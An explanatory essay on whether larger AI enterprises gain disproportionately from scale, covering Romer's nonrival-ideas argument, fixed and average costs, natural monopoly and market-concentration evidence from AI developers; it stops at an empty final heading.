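# Increasing returns from nonrival ideas, fixed costs and learning by doing

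## Returns to scale and what a disproportionate gain would mean

Returns to scale describe how a producer's output responds when it increases all of its inputs, such as workers, machines and energy, by the same proportion. If a firm doubles every input and its output exactly doubles, it has constant returns to scale. If output more than doubles, returns are increasing, and if output less than doubles, they are decreasing. The subject goes back at least to Adam Smith's account of the pin factory, and it bears on both why economies grow and why a few very large firms dominate some industries.

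Returns to scale also matter for artificial intelligence. Leading AI systems need so much computing power, or compute, that few organisations can pay for them. If rewards grow more than in proportion to size, those few could pull ahead of everyone else. An AI enterprise is any body under one direction that develops and runs AI, which could be a company, a state programme or a population of AI copies acting together.

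Economists give three reasons why a larger producer may gain more than in proportion to its size: any number of people can use the same idea at once, fixed costs are spread over more output, and producers learn by producing. But ideas may get harder to find as research goes on, and they tend to spread to rivals who did not pay for them.

### One input or all of them

Returns to scale are easy to confuse with diminishing returns. *Theories of Endogenous Growth* (Parker, 2010), a coursebook chapter for economics students, uses "diminishing returns" for a change in one input while the others stay fixed, and "returns to scale" for a change in many or all inputs together.

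Suppose an AI laboratory with 10 engineers and 1,000 chips completes 100 experiments a month. It hires 10 more engineers but buys no chips, and the number rises to 141. Another 10 engineers bring it to 173, and 10 more to 200. Each batch of engineers adds less than the one before (41 experiments, then 32, then 27), because more people are sharing the same chips. Now go back to the start and double both inputs. With 20 engineers and 2,000 chips the laboratory completes 200 experiments, exactly twice the original number. So it has diminishing returns to engineers and constant returns to scale, and there is no contradiction in that. (The invented figures follow a simple rule: experiments equal the square root of engineers times chips.)

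Economists use an elasticity to measure the percentage change in output that follows a one percent change in an input. In the laboratory the elasticity is about 0.5 for engineers and 0.5 for chips, so raising both by one percent raises output by about one percent. Returns are increasing if the elasticity for all inputs together is above one, and decreasing if it is below one. This combined elasticity can change with size, so a firm may have increasing returns while it is small and lose them later.

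CORE Econ's *Economies of scale and the cost advantages of large-scale production*, a section of an online economics textbook, gives the example of a taxi firm that doubles its cars and drivers in a city. Trips could more than double, because a free car is more likely to be near each customer. A brewery that doubles the material in a pipe more than doubles the amount of liquid the pipe can carry.

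The need for supervision works against increasing returns. In CORE Econ's illustration, one person can direct 10 others. An owner with 10 production workers needs no supervisors, an owner with 100 needs 10, and an owner with 1,000 needs 100 supervisors plus 10 managers to direct them. Overhead rises from zero to 10 staff per hundred workers, and then to 11. In this example, it never exceeds about 11.1, however many layers the firm adds. Supervision would seriously hold back a very large organisation only if the extra layers also caused other problems, such as slower decisions.

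For AI the increase could be much steeper. A developer uses compute to train a model and then to run it, which is called inference. In an example from the research group Epoch AI, an enterprise starts with equal amounts of each. Doubling inference compute lets it run twice as many copies of the model, which doubles output. Doubling training compute as well produces a better model that gets twice as much work from each unit of inference, so output quadruples. The elasticity of output is one for each kind of compute and two for both together.

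Epoch AI's earlier work suggested values around one for the training figure, but with substantial uncertainty. In practice, developers can trade training against inference only within a limited range, often a few factors of ten, and for any given task more training eventually brings no meaningful improvement. The example also assumes constant prices, but an enterprise that quadruples its output may have to sell it for less.

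### Rival, nonrival and excludable goods

Much of the case for increasing returns rests on the difference between rival and nonrival inputs, which the economist Paul Romer set out in two works published in 1990. One of them, *Endogenous Technological Change*, sorts goods by two attributes. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents others from using it, and nonrival if one person's use doesn't limit anyone else's at all. A good is excludable if its owner can prevent others from using it. Rivalry depends only on technology, while excludability also depends on the law.

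A chip is rival because capacity used for one firm's computation cannot be used for another's at the same time. It is also excludable, since whoever holds the chip can deny everyone else access.

A training method, such as a better procedure for adjusting a model as it learns, is nonrival. Parker compares knowledge to a recipe for chocolate-chip cookies, which everyone can use at once, unlike the chocolate chips themselves. Whether the method is excludable depends on what its discoverer does with it. Anyone can apply it once it appears in a published paper. Patents help in some industries, but in Parker's example, a company that finds that a curved tool works better than a straight one probably cannot patent every useful curve. Inventors in that position often keep their discoveries secret and hope that competitors will take a long time to work them out. A training method that a laboratory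 keeps secret is only partly excludable, since rivals may rediscover it or hire someone who knows it.

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Secret weights are nonrival, because a copy works as well as the original, and excludable for as long as they stay secret. Theft can end an owner's exclusive use of a design without stopping the owner from using it. *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?* (Romer 1990) takes some examples from the newspapers. Two former employees of the chemical company Du Pont had demanded $10 million under threat of revealing how it made Lycra. Another firm had used illicitly acquired drawings and formulas to make replacement blades for General Electric's turbines, a design in which General Electric said it had invested more than $200 million. Du Pont could still make Lycra, and General Electric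 could still make its blades. Likewise, a laboratory whose weights were copied would still have a working model but would lose exclusive use of it.

Some developers give up exclusive use of their models by publishing the weights. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the most capable of these open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. A laboratory may therefore keep a model's weights secret for years and still find that others have something about as good within months.

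Using a nonrival idea on a larger scale still requires more of other inputs. Jones (2004) observes in *Growth and Ideas* that the same chip design can serve one factory or ten, but every factory needs its own workers and materials. Similarly, every running copy of a model needs chips.

Unlike people, the copies do not need separate training. Romer counts a person's ability to add as rival, because the person who has it cannot be in two places at once and training a second person costs as much as training the first. A model's ability to add lies in its weights, which a developer can copy at almost no cost. A population of AI copies is therefore an unusual enterprise by the standards of growth theory, because its skills are nonrival even though the chips it runs on are as rival as any factory machine.

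### Fixed, marginal and average cost

Costs are another way to describe the advantages of size. A fixed cost stays the same however much a producer makes. Marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit, and average cost, or unit cost, is total cost divided by the number of units.

CORE Econ's *Production and costs* uses a small car maker with fixed costs of $80,000 a day and a marginal cost of $14,400 per car. If it makes 10 cars a day, each costs $22,400 on average. At 30 cars the average is $17,067, and at 50 it is $16,000. In symbols, with F for fixed cost, c for marginal cost and Q for the number of cars:

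average cost = c + F/Q

The share F/Q shrinks as output grows, so average cost keeps falling towards $14,400 without ever reaching it.

That result depends on a constant marginal cost. CORE Econ also gives a version in which each extra car costs more than the last, as may happen when machines break down under heavy use or workers need overtime pay. Average cost then falls from $26,200 at 5 cars a day to $11,000 at 25, but rises to $13,375 at 50. Producing more lowers average cost only until the rise in marginal cost outweighs the saving from spreading fixed costs over more cars.

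A nonrival good fits this scheme. Romer describes it as having a high cost for the first unit and none for later units. General Electric's first drawing of a turbine blade, for example, may have taken millions of dollars of engineering work, but the other copies were made on a photocopier. Training a model is like producing the first drawing, but running it is not quite like photocopying, because every answer takes chips and electricity. The marginal cost of AI output therefore stays above zero.

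Fixed and variable costs are both large. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for inference. The first sum is roughly a fixed cost and the second a variable one, though Epoch AI does not label them that way. When customers send more questions, the inference bill rises but the cost of having trained the model does not change. The fixed cost also covers more than the final training run, which produces the finished model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* drew on the accounts of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final runs took less than half of their research compute.

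Fixed costs can still change from year to year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to pay a new and usually larger fixed cost for each generation of models, so it may have little time to spread each one over sales.

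### Three meanings of "disproportionately stronger"

The claim that a larger AI enterprise grows disproportionately stronger could mean that its output rises more than in proportion to its inputs (increasing returns to scale), that its unit cost is lower than that of smaller rivals, or that its lead over those rivals keeps widening. These claims are easy to confuse, but each needs separate evidence.

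Returns to scale and unit cost can move differently because returns to scale compare quantities of inputs and output, while unit cost also depends on prices. CORE Econ points out that unit cost may fall with size even under constant or decreasing returns in production, if there are fixed costs to spread. Large food retailers also get better terms from their suppliers, which lowers their costs without making them more efficient. Conversely, an AI developer might get more than twice the output from twice the chips, but its unit cost need not fall if its orders drive up the price of chips.

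Neither of these determines whether a lead will widen. Suppose two enterprises, Large and Small, pay the same prices for their inputs. Both have returns that increase so strongly that doubling all inputs quadruples the number of tasks completed.

| Year | Enterprise | Spending on inputs | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large | $20 million | 400,000 | $50 |
| 1 | Small | $10 million | 100,000 | $100 |
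| 2 | Large | $40 million | 1,600,000 | $25 |
| 2 | Small | $20 million | 400,000 | $50 |
| 3 | Large | $60 million | 3,600,000 | $16.67 |
| 3 | Small | $50 million | 2,500,000 | $20 |

In the first year, Large has twice the inputs of Small, completes four times as many tasks and does each for half the money. In the second year, both double their inputs, and Large still completes four times as many tasks. The difference has grown from 300,000 tasks to 1.2 million. But such differences grow when a whole industry is expanding, even if relative positions stay the same, so the ratio is the safer guide.

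In the third year investors back Small heavily, and Large's lead shrinks both as a ratio, to 1.44, and in tasks, to 1.1 million. Large still benefits from its size. With 20 percent more inputs than Small, it completes 44 percent more tasks, and it is still the cheaper of the two. Increasing returns magnify whatever difference in inputs exists at the time, but they do not guarantee that the difference will last.

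A lead can also widen without increasing returns. Two enterprises may start out equal, both with constant returns. If one expands its inputs by 50 percent a year, perhaps because it has more patient investors, and the other expands by 20 percent, the first will be about three times as large as the second after five years.

A gain for a whole economy also does not imply that one enterprise within it will pull ahead of the others. In Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, as Romer describes it, every firm is free to use the entire stock of technology, so better technology makes the whole economy more productive without giving any firm an advantage. Epoch AI extends its compute example to an imagined economy in which AI makes computer chips and puts all of its output back into making more of them. Growth accelerates, but the model contains only one AI economy and no rivals, so we cannot infer from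 it who would pull ahead. To pull ahead, an enterprise would need an advantage the others lack, either knowledge they cannot get or inputs that grow faster than theirs.

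## The view that nonrival ideas make scale pay more than in proportion

A producer that grows has to buy more of almost everything it uses, but it can reuse the knowledge it already has. Romer built his theory of growth on this fact. He argued that any process that uses ideas as an input alongside workers and machines must have increasing returns to scale. If he is right, a larger AI enterprise could gain more than in proportion to its size, but only under a further condition.

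### The replication argument

Romer's example is a firm that makes hard disk drives. It spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on the design of a 20-megabyte drive, builds a $10 million factory and hires 100 workers, who make 100,000 drives a year. To double its yearly output from 2 million megabytes of storage to 4 million, the firm can build a second, identical factory and hire another 100 workers. It does not need more engineering time, because both factories can use the same design.

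Now suppose the firm had put 20,000 hours into the design and had come up with a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory and workers could make. With two factories and 200 workers, it would produce 6 million megabytes a year. The firm would have doubled all of its inputs, including the engineering time, and tripled its output. (Romer gives the totals in trillions of megabytes, but 100,000 drives of 20 megabytes hold 2 million.)

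To put this in general terms, let X stand for all the rival inputs, A for the stock of ideas, and F for the production function, which is the rule that turns inputs into output. Building a second factory with the same design means that, for any number c above one,

F(A, cX) = cF(A, X)

So there are constant returns to the rival inputs alone. And if better ideas raise output at all, then improving them as well must give something extra:

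F(cA, cX) > cF(A, X)

This means that rival inputs and ideas, taken together, have increasing returns. The argument does not depend on how the factory works or what kind of idea is involved.

Economists often use the formula Y = A·K^(1/3)·L^(2/3), where Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. If A is 10 and K and L are both 100, output is 1,000. Doubling capital and labour raises output to 2,000, because their exponents add up to one. Doubling A as well raises it to 4,000.

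But an enterprise cannot double A directly. It can double its spending on research, but A may then rise by more or less than a factor of two. In the disk example, twice the engineering time made the design only 50 percent better. The table uses the same formula to show what happens when an enterprise doubles its capital, labour and research.

| Improvement in A from twice the research | Output compared with before |
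|---|---|
| 100 percent | 4 times |
| 50 percent | 3 times |
| 10 percent | 2.2 times |
| 1 percent | 2.02 times |
| None | 2 times |

Every row except the last shows increasing returns, but in the fourth row they are barely noticeable. The replication argument therefore establishes the direction of the effect but not its size. The size depends on how much new knowledge a given research effort produces, which economists describe with an idea production function.

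### Why competition leaves nothing to pay for ideas

Increasing returns are also hard to reconcile with the standard economic account of competition. In that account, each firm is too small to affect the market price, and each input earns its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of it.

In the example with an output of 1,000, one more unit of capital adds about 3.33 units of output, so the owners of 100 units of capital earn 333. One more unit of labour adds about 6.67, so the workers earn 667. Together they receive 1,000, which is everything the firm makes. This is no accident of the numbers. According to a theorem of the mathematician Leonhard Euler, whenever there are constant returns to a set of inputs, paying each of them its marginal product uses up the whole output:

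K × (marginal product of K) + L × (marginal product of L) = Y/3 + 2Y/3 = Y

Ideas are productive too. One more unit of A would add 100 units of output, so by the same principle the people who supplied the 10 units of A should also receive 1,000. The claims total 2,000, but the firm has only 1,000 to distribute.

In *Increasing Returns and New Developments in the Theory of Growth*, Romer (1989) explains the same difficulty in terms of costs. Research is a fixed cost of introducing a product and adds nothing to marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. If competition forces the price down to marginal cost, the firm can pay for its factory and its workers but never recovers what it spent on research. Patents do not restore perfect competition, because they work by giving the inventor a temporary monopoly. Someone who pays for research in the hope of profit must therefore have market power,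 the ability to charge more than marginal cost.

In Romer's model, increasing returns do not lead to one giant firm taking over. Each firm invents a new good, has a permanent patent on it and sells it at a markup. Other firms can invent different goods, and they keep entering until the markup only just repays the cost of a design. Firms therefore make no more than a normal return on their investment, even though each has market power over its own product.

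Frontier AI fits this model badly, because a handful of developers sell products that can often replace one another. Romer acknowledged that he and others had assumed a very large number of firms, each with its own distinct good, partly to avoid the ambiguities that arise when a few firms react to each other's moves. He expected economists would eventually have to weaken this assumption. His model shows that increasing returns are compatible with many firms, but it cannot predict how many AI developers will survive.

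### From the 1986 model to the size of the population

Romer's earlier model, from 1986, produces increasing returns in a different way. It treats capital and knowledge as a single input, and each firm benefits from the economy's total stock of that input as well as from its own. Suppose a firm's output is the square root of three things multiplied together: its own capital, its own labour and the economy's total capital. If the firm doubles its own capital and labour, its output doubles, so the firm alone has constant returns. But if every firm does so, total capital doubles as well and each firm's output rises to about 2.8 times what it was, so the economy as a whole has increasing returns.

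With increasing returns, investment can earn the most in the most advanced country, so capital and people flow there. Growth can also speed up over time. Romer compared growth in output per hour in the leading economy of each period. It was roughly zero in the Netherlands from 1700 to 1785, 0.5 percent a year in the United Kingdom from 1785 to 1820, 1.4 percent there from 1820 to 1890, and 2.3 percent in the United States from 1890 to 1970. Increasing returns would produce this pattern, although Romer granted that improving legal and social institutions could also explain it.

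By 1989 he had rejected the treatment of knowledge in his 1986 model. He had assumed that a firm which doubled all its rival inputs would get less than twice the output, so that something would be left over for research. He now called this assumption "no more than a finesse", since a second identical factory must be able to produce as much as the first.

Jones sums up the corrected theory as a chain in which the nonrivalry of ideas leads to increasing returns, which rule out perfect competition. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, extends it to the size of the population. One more computer makes one worker more productive, while the code for the first spreadsheet could do the same for any number of workers. Output per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas rather than ideas per person. In the simplest version of his model, output is A^σ times the number of workers in production,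 where σ (sigma) measures how strong the increasing returns are. A larger population contains more researchers, who find more ideas, each of which can benefit everyone.

William Petty, an early writer on taxation, remarked as early as 1682 that one "ingenious curious man" was more likely to turn up among 4 million people than among 400. Jones cites 1993 work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that growth rates rose along with the world's population over thousands of years. This is some evidence that scale helps humanity as a whole. It is much weaker evidence that scale helps a single enterprise, because over such a long period good ideas had time to spread far beyond the people who found them.

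Romer's 1990 theory also includes an equation in which a constant number of researchers makes technology grow at a constant rate. Jones rejects that equation on the evidence, but the replication argument for increasing returns doesn't depend on it. He points out that an economy that obeyed the equation would keep growing even if knowledge were as rival as a machine.

### Weights as ideas and chips as rival inputs

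In an AI enterprise, model weights and training methods belong to A, while chips, electricity, buildings and staff belong to X. Running a second set of copies on a second set of chips is like building a second disk factory, and training a better model is like spending more time on the design. Training uses rival chips, just as design work uses engineers' time. A frontier model may need tens of thousands of chips to train, but a single copy runs on a few dozen.

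In Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) derive the quadrupling of output in the earlier example, where an enterprise doubled both its training and its inference compute. Let T be the compute that a developer spends on training and I the compute it spends on inference. They make two assumptions:

- With a given model, output is proportional to I.
- A developer can divide T by any factor x and still get the same output if it multiplies I by x^c, where c is a positive number.

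Imagine that the developer cuts its training compute all the way down to one unit, which means dividing it by T. To make up for this, it must multiply its inference compute by T^c. Its output is the same as before and is proportional to inference compute, so

output is proportional to I × T^c

Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by 2^(1+c), which is 4 if c is 1, about 2.8 if c is 0.5, and 2 if c is 0 and training makes no difference. The formula cannot hold without limit, because better training cannot reduce the compute needed to produce a token (a word or part of a word) below about one arithmetic operation.

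This quadrupling could come from the way we count the inputs. Jones warns that increasing returns can appear by mistake when one input is measured per worker. Suppose a company's output is the number of its employees times the training each has received. If it doubles both, its output quadruples, which looks like strongly increasing returns. But it is now giving twice as much training to twice as many people, so total training has also quadrupled, and human skill therefore brings only constant returns.

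The same calculation gives a different result for AI, because T is already a total. A company that trains 1,000 employees at $100,000 each spends $100 million, and training another 1,000 costs another $100 million. A developer that spends $100 million training a model can run 1,000 copies or 2,000 without training it again. Better technology can raise output per worker whether the workers are humans or AIs, but only AI workers can share one training run. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that increasing returns are more plausible in an economy where AI does most of the work than in a human economy.

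*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) applies this to the growth of a whole economy. Firms can reinvest their output in machines, but they can't use it to make more people. If AI could do the work that people do, firms could expand their workforce by buying chips. All the main inputs would then grow along with output, new ideas would make those inputs more productive, and growth would accelerate. The paper also shows that growth could become explosive even without increasing returns, because firms could build their workforce. So if growth did take off after automation, that would not prove that ideas caused it, let alone that they favoured the largest enterprises.

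### A larger enterprise needs better ideas

*AI and the Economy* (2026) mentions several features of AI that could bring increasing returns and strengthen leading firms. Models are expensive to develop and cheap to replicate, they can serve many users at once, and they improve with data and use. The first two features are not enough on their own, though they are often treated as if they were. Cheap copying lets an enterprise expand without paying for its ideas again, but it does not make each chip in a large enterprise do more work than a chip in a small one.

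Suppose a small laboratory has 1,000 chips, a large one has 100,000, and both run the same openly available model. The large laboratory completes 100 times as many tasks with 100 times as many chips, so returns to scale are constant even though the model is nonrival. It would complete more than 100 times as many tasks only if its size brought it more or better ideas.

Output might grow more than in proportion to scale because a laboratory that finds a better method can use it on all its chips. A method that gets 10 percent more work out of every chip is equivalent to 100 extra chips for the small laboratory and 10,000 for the large one. If finding the method ties up 1,000 chips for a year, the small laboratory would have to stop all its other work to look for it, and would then need ten years of using the method to make up the lost work. The large laboratory would make it up in about five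 weeks. If only the large laboratory has the method, it completes 110 times as many tasks as the small one with 100 times as many chips.

The extra 10 percent lasts only as long as the small laboratory lacks the method. Romer describes how the economist Zvi Griliches, in 1979, divided the results of research into a part that a firm can keep for itself and a part that becomes available to everyone. Only the part that a firm keeps can put it ahead of its rivals. If the method leaks out, it is still nonrival, but both laboratories get 10 percent more from their chips and the ratio between them goes back to 100.

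Size can also bring better ideas through large training runs, since a model's weights are a kind of knowledge. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, doubt that this advantage will last. In their analysis of systems that learn to predict the next token in a fixed mix of text, each addition of raw compute improves capability less than the last. They conclude that even a company that increases its compute exponentially faster than others will eventually have models that are only slightly more capable.

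If they are right, the benefit that Erdil and Besiroglu expect from T fades as training runs grow, and the largest developers move back towards constant returns. But the result applies only to extra compute with the same training objective, not to a developer that uses its size to discover better training methods or to teach its models differently. A large enterprise's advantage might then come more from its research than from the size of its training runs.

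### Ideas that exist only in people and machines

The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine reject the premise that ideas are nonrival inputs, as the economist Dietrich Vollrath discusses in *Embedded Ideas and Economic Growth* (The Growth Economics Blog, 2015). The ability to solve differential equations, for example, exists only in particular people, who can't be in two places at once. If all useful ideas were like this, every input would be rival, production would have constant returns, and competitive markets could pay for every input.

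In an extract that Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* reprinted in 2017, Vollrath sets out three statements that cannot all be true:

- Doubling all the rival inputs doubles output.
- Nonrival ideas earn some part of output.
- Rival inputs earn their full marginal product.

Romer drops the claim that rival inputs earn their full marginal product. Boldrin and Levine keep it, so they must deny that nonrival ideas earn anything. Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott deny that doubling the rival inputs doubles output.

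Vollrath thinks Boldrin and Levine have confused rivalry with excludability. When someone learns to solve differential equations, nobody else becomes worse at it. Almost no one can copy Roger Federer's tennis skills, but after years of practice Novak Djokovic and Rafael Nadal acquired enough of them to beat him sometimes, and Federer did not lose his own skills as a result. In Vollrath's view, a person's skill is hard to copy, and therefore highly excludable, but it is still nonrival.

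A reader of the blog objected that the time and effort behind such a skill are what count, and that both are rival. The reader wrote that Vollrath's reasoning would make apples nonrival too, since two farmers who do the same work can each have one. Vollrath answered that an apple is rival but the qualities that make a variety desirable are not, because any number of orchards can grow apples with the same taste and texture.

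The reader has the stronger argument about returns to scale, which depend on whether a producer has to pay again when it expands. A hospital that wants twice as many surgeons must find and train twice as many, even though the new surgeons take nothing from the old ones. Romer himself counted a person's ability to add as rival for this reason. This point does not extend to all ideas. Making another copy of a design costs a trivial amount compared with creating it, which is Romer's reply to people who object that a design, too, always exists on some sheet of paper or disk. He adds that his argument works just as well if copying is very cheap rather than free. Jones adds that we can count the sheets of paper among the rival inputs. A firm with two factories may need two blueprints, as it needs two sets of machines, but only one design.

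Weights clearly count as part of the design, since they are so easy to copy. The objection applies more strongly to what an AI developer's staff know. If a laboratory's success depends on a few researchers with good judgement about which experiments to run, the laboratory cannot double that judgement by copying a file.

Vollrath concedes to Romer's critics that Romer probably overstated the importance of monopoly. If an idea is hard enough to copy, the few firms that master it can compete with one another and still all charge more than marginal cost. AI developers with similar models may be closer to this case than to one in which each firm has a patent on its own product.

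A more practical objection is that no firm can really double all of its rival inputs. It may have only one gifted manager, or there may be no second site with a large enough power supply. Romer replies that this has no bearing on what would happen if the firm could double everything. He is right about the production function, but a growing enterprise still faces the shortage. Suppose a developer doubles its chips but cannot double its best managers, and with unchanged ideas its output rises to only 1.8 times its previous level. Its ideas would then have to improve by about 11 percent just to restore constant returns.

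### The Clark Center poll

Romer shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics with William Nordhaus. The Kent Clark Center, which polls panels of leading economists, asked them whether the nonrivalry of ideas makes increasing returns "an essential feature of technological change in a market economy". The median answer on its US panel was "Agree", with a median confidence of 6 out of 10. Nordhaus called the statement one of the central insights of economics.

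Several panellists agreed, subject to conditions that Romer had already stated. José Scheinkman considered the statement true if doubling all rival inputs doubles output, and he found this assumption natural. On the Kent Clark Center's European panel, Per Krusell noted that the returns to everything except ideas must be at least constant. Carl Shapiro emphasized that developing an idea is a fixed cost, and thought the conclusion would follow even if ideas could not pass between firms.

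David Autor objected that he did not know what "essential" meant and that patents make ideas rival in a market economy. By Romer's definitions the point about patents is mistaken, because a patent stops others from using an idea but does not change the fact that everyone could use it at once. Still, Autor's remark points to a real cost, because a firm barred from using a patented method has to find another way to do the same thing, and society can end up paying more than once for essentially the same knowledge.

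Daron Acemoglu accepted that technology involves fixed costs and market power, but doubted that they amount to simple increasing returns, because firms duplicate each other's work and take business and ideas from one another. If two laboratories each spend $1 billion on finding the same training method, they have spent $2 billion on one idea. If a new model mainly draws customers away from a slightly older one, its owner gains far more than the economy does, so the owner can have good reason to keep investing even if returns to society are not increasing.

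Pol Antràs and John Vickers, both on the European panel, distinguished between producing goods and producing new technologies, and accepted increasing returns only for goods. The replication argument may explain why. A second disk factory identical to the first doubles the output of drives, but a second research laboratory with the same people running the same experiments would make the same discoveries and add nothing. To get more ideas from twice the research staff, an enterprise has to give the new researchers different problems, which may be harder or less valuable than the ones it chose first.

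## The view that fixed costs favour the largest producer

While nonrival ideas affect how much an enterprise can produce from its inputs, fixed costs affect its cost per unit. A frontier model costs billions of dollars to develop before it earns any revenue, and a developer with more customers can spread that cost over more sales. On this view, the largest producer has the lowest unit cost, can undercut its competitors and may end up with most of the market.

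### How average cost falls with volume

Suppose a developer spends F to create a model and then c to produce each unit of output, where a unit might be a certain number of tokens. Producing q units costs F + cq. Dividing by q gives the same formula as for the car maker with constant marginal cost:

average cost = F/q + c

Let F be $10 billion and c be $1.

| Units sold | Fixed cost per unit | Average cost | Saving from the last doubling |
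|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | $1.00 | $2.00 | |
| 20 billion | $0.50 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| 40 billion | $0.25 | $1.25 | $0.25 |
| 80 billion | $0.125 | $1.125 | $0.125 |

Each doubling of output lowers average cost by half as much as the one before, and average cost never falls as low as $1. A developer that sells 40 billion units has a cost advantage of 75 cents per unit over one that sells 10 billion. If both grow tenfold, the advantage shrinks to 7.5 cents.

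A developer gains more by growing when fixed costs are a larger share of its total costs. At 10 billion units, fixed costs are half the total, and one percent more output lowers average cost by about 0.5 percent. At 40 billion units, they are one fifth of the total, and the same percentage increase lowers average cost by only 0.2 percent.

A small producer can lose money at a price that is profitable for a larger one. If the market price p is $1.50, each unit brings in 50 cents more than its marginal cost c, so a developer must sell F/(p − c), or 20 billion units, to recover its fixed cost F of $10 billion. A developer that sells 10 billion units loses $5 billion, while one that sells 40 billion makes a profit of $10 billion.

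All of this assumes that every developer has the same F and c. A developer that sells 20 billion units but produces each for 75 cents has an average cost of $1.25, the same as a rival twice its size with a marginal cost of $1. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company and its competitors, mentions that Google trains and serves its models on its own chips, which can make inference cheaper. A company that runs a model whose weights someone else has published pays almost none of F.

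### Natural monopoly

An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market for less than several firms could. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give the formal condition, which economists call subadditivity. If C is the cost of producing a given quantity, and two firms divide the total Q into Q1 and Q2, then

C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

In the example above, one developer can supply 40 billion units for $50 billion. Two developers that supply 20 billion units each spend $60 billion in total, because each pays F.

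Goldstein and Salib imagine a factory that could make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. If another firm built a second one, competition would push the price down to marginal cost, and neither firm would recover the cost of its factory. Other firms therefore have little reason to build one. Railways have similar costs, and some legal scholars have argued that AI does too, since training a frontier model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap.

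With a constant marginal cost, the condition holds at any market size but matters less as the market grows. At 40 billion units, a second developer adds 20 percent to the total cost of supplying the market. At 400 billion units it adds 2.4 percent, which customers might be happy to pay for a choice of supplier. Market growth would therefore weaken the case for a single producer if F stayed at $10 billion.

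Goldstein and Salib accept that a frontier training run is a huge fixed cost but deny that AI is a natural monopoly, mainly because a competitor can make a nearly equivalent model a few months later for a fraction of the cost.

### Fixed costs that grow with the market

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton explained why F may not stay the same. His argument concerns sunk costs, which a firm cannot recover by leaving the industry. A firm can resell a building, for example, but not an advertising campaign or a failed training run. Sutton distinguished the sunk costs a firm must pay to enter an industry from those it chooses to pay to attract customers, such as advertising and research. Economists call the second kind endogenous sunk costs because competition within the industry determines how large they are.

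Suppose customers together pay $40 billion a year more than the marginal cost of what they buy. If each firm has a fixed cost of $10 billion a year, at most four firms can cover their costs. If the market grows tenfold and the fixed cost does not change, up to 40 firms can. But if customers prefer better products, and a firm can improve its product by spending more, each firm has a reason to raise its spending as the market grows. If each firm's fixed cost rises to $100 billion a year, the larger market can still support at most four firms.

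Sutton tested the idea on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Larger markets tended to be less concentrated in industries with little advertising, such as salt and sugar, but a few firms could keep a large share of even the biggest markets in industries with heavy advertising.

Much of what AI developers spend is optional in Sutton's sense. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only a minority of that went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for things like experiments and unreleased models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also observe that AI laboratories often put a large part of their compute into experiments, though they say that how research spending is divided among its inputs is one of the biggest unknowns. The fixed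 cost of any one model may therefore be far below the cost of staying at the frontier, which depends on what rivals spend.

Sutton's mechanism also requires customers to care about quality, and some do. According to Sacra, Anthropic charges five times as much per token for Fable 5.1 as for Sonnet 5.5, its faster model. Part of the difference may reflect Fable's higher running costs.

Anthropic's spending has risen steeply, but its sales have risen faster. In *Anthropic's IPO*, Lorica (2026) reports that the company had revenue of $41 million and computing costs of $433 million in 2023. By the third quarter of 2026, annualized computing costs had risen about 90-fold and annualized revenue more than 1,600-fold. This doesn't refute Sutton, since the company had hardly any customers in 2023. If he is right, spending should keep pace with sales once the market is established.

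### Price wars and new entrants

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue that the market for foundation models, large general models that developers can adapt to many tasks, may tend towards concentration. They cite economies of scale and also economies of scope, which arise when making several products together costs less than making them separately. The same model can write code, summarise documents and deal with customers, so its developer can spread F over several markets. They worry that the market could tip, meaning that one firm gets so far ahead that others can no longer compete.

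Yet most of what they observed at the time was evidence against this view. When they circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technological lead. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced models that surpassed the original GPT-4. On a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers to the same request, the top model had a 55.3 percent chance of beating the second and only a 57.7 percent chance of beating the fourth. The third-placed model came from Elon Musk's xAI, which released it when the company was 17 months old.

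Price competition was just as intense. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of output by 92 percent in less than 20 months, and Meta was giving its Llama models away. Korinek and Vipra cite observers who thought the leading laboratories' prices barely covered their variable costs. They compare this to Bertrand competition, in which firms with nearly identical products undercut each other until price equals marginal cost.

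Low prices are weaker evidence against natural monopoly than they seem, because firms that sell at marginal cost, like the owners of the two ping-pong factories, will eventually drop out unless investors keep covering their losses. The arrival of new firms is harder to explain, since a natural monopoly should discourage them. Korinek and Vipra suggest that entrants expect very large rewards later. If so, some of them may be betting that the market will become concentrated and that they will survive. Korinek and Vipra also note that OpenAI kept a significant lead in users and revenue even after rivals had matched its technology.

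Since then, at least one developer has earned well above its variable costs. Anthropic had a gross margin of 40 percent in 2025, according to a press report used by Epoch AI, so it spent 60 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers. Lorica reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, even after the cost of training new models. But price competition has continued. Sacra describes aggressive price cuts by OpenAI, and Anthropic estimated that its own cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

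### What Anthropic's filing shows

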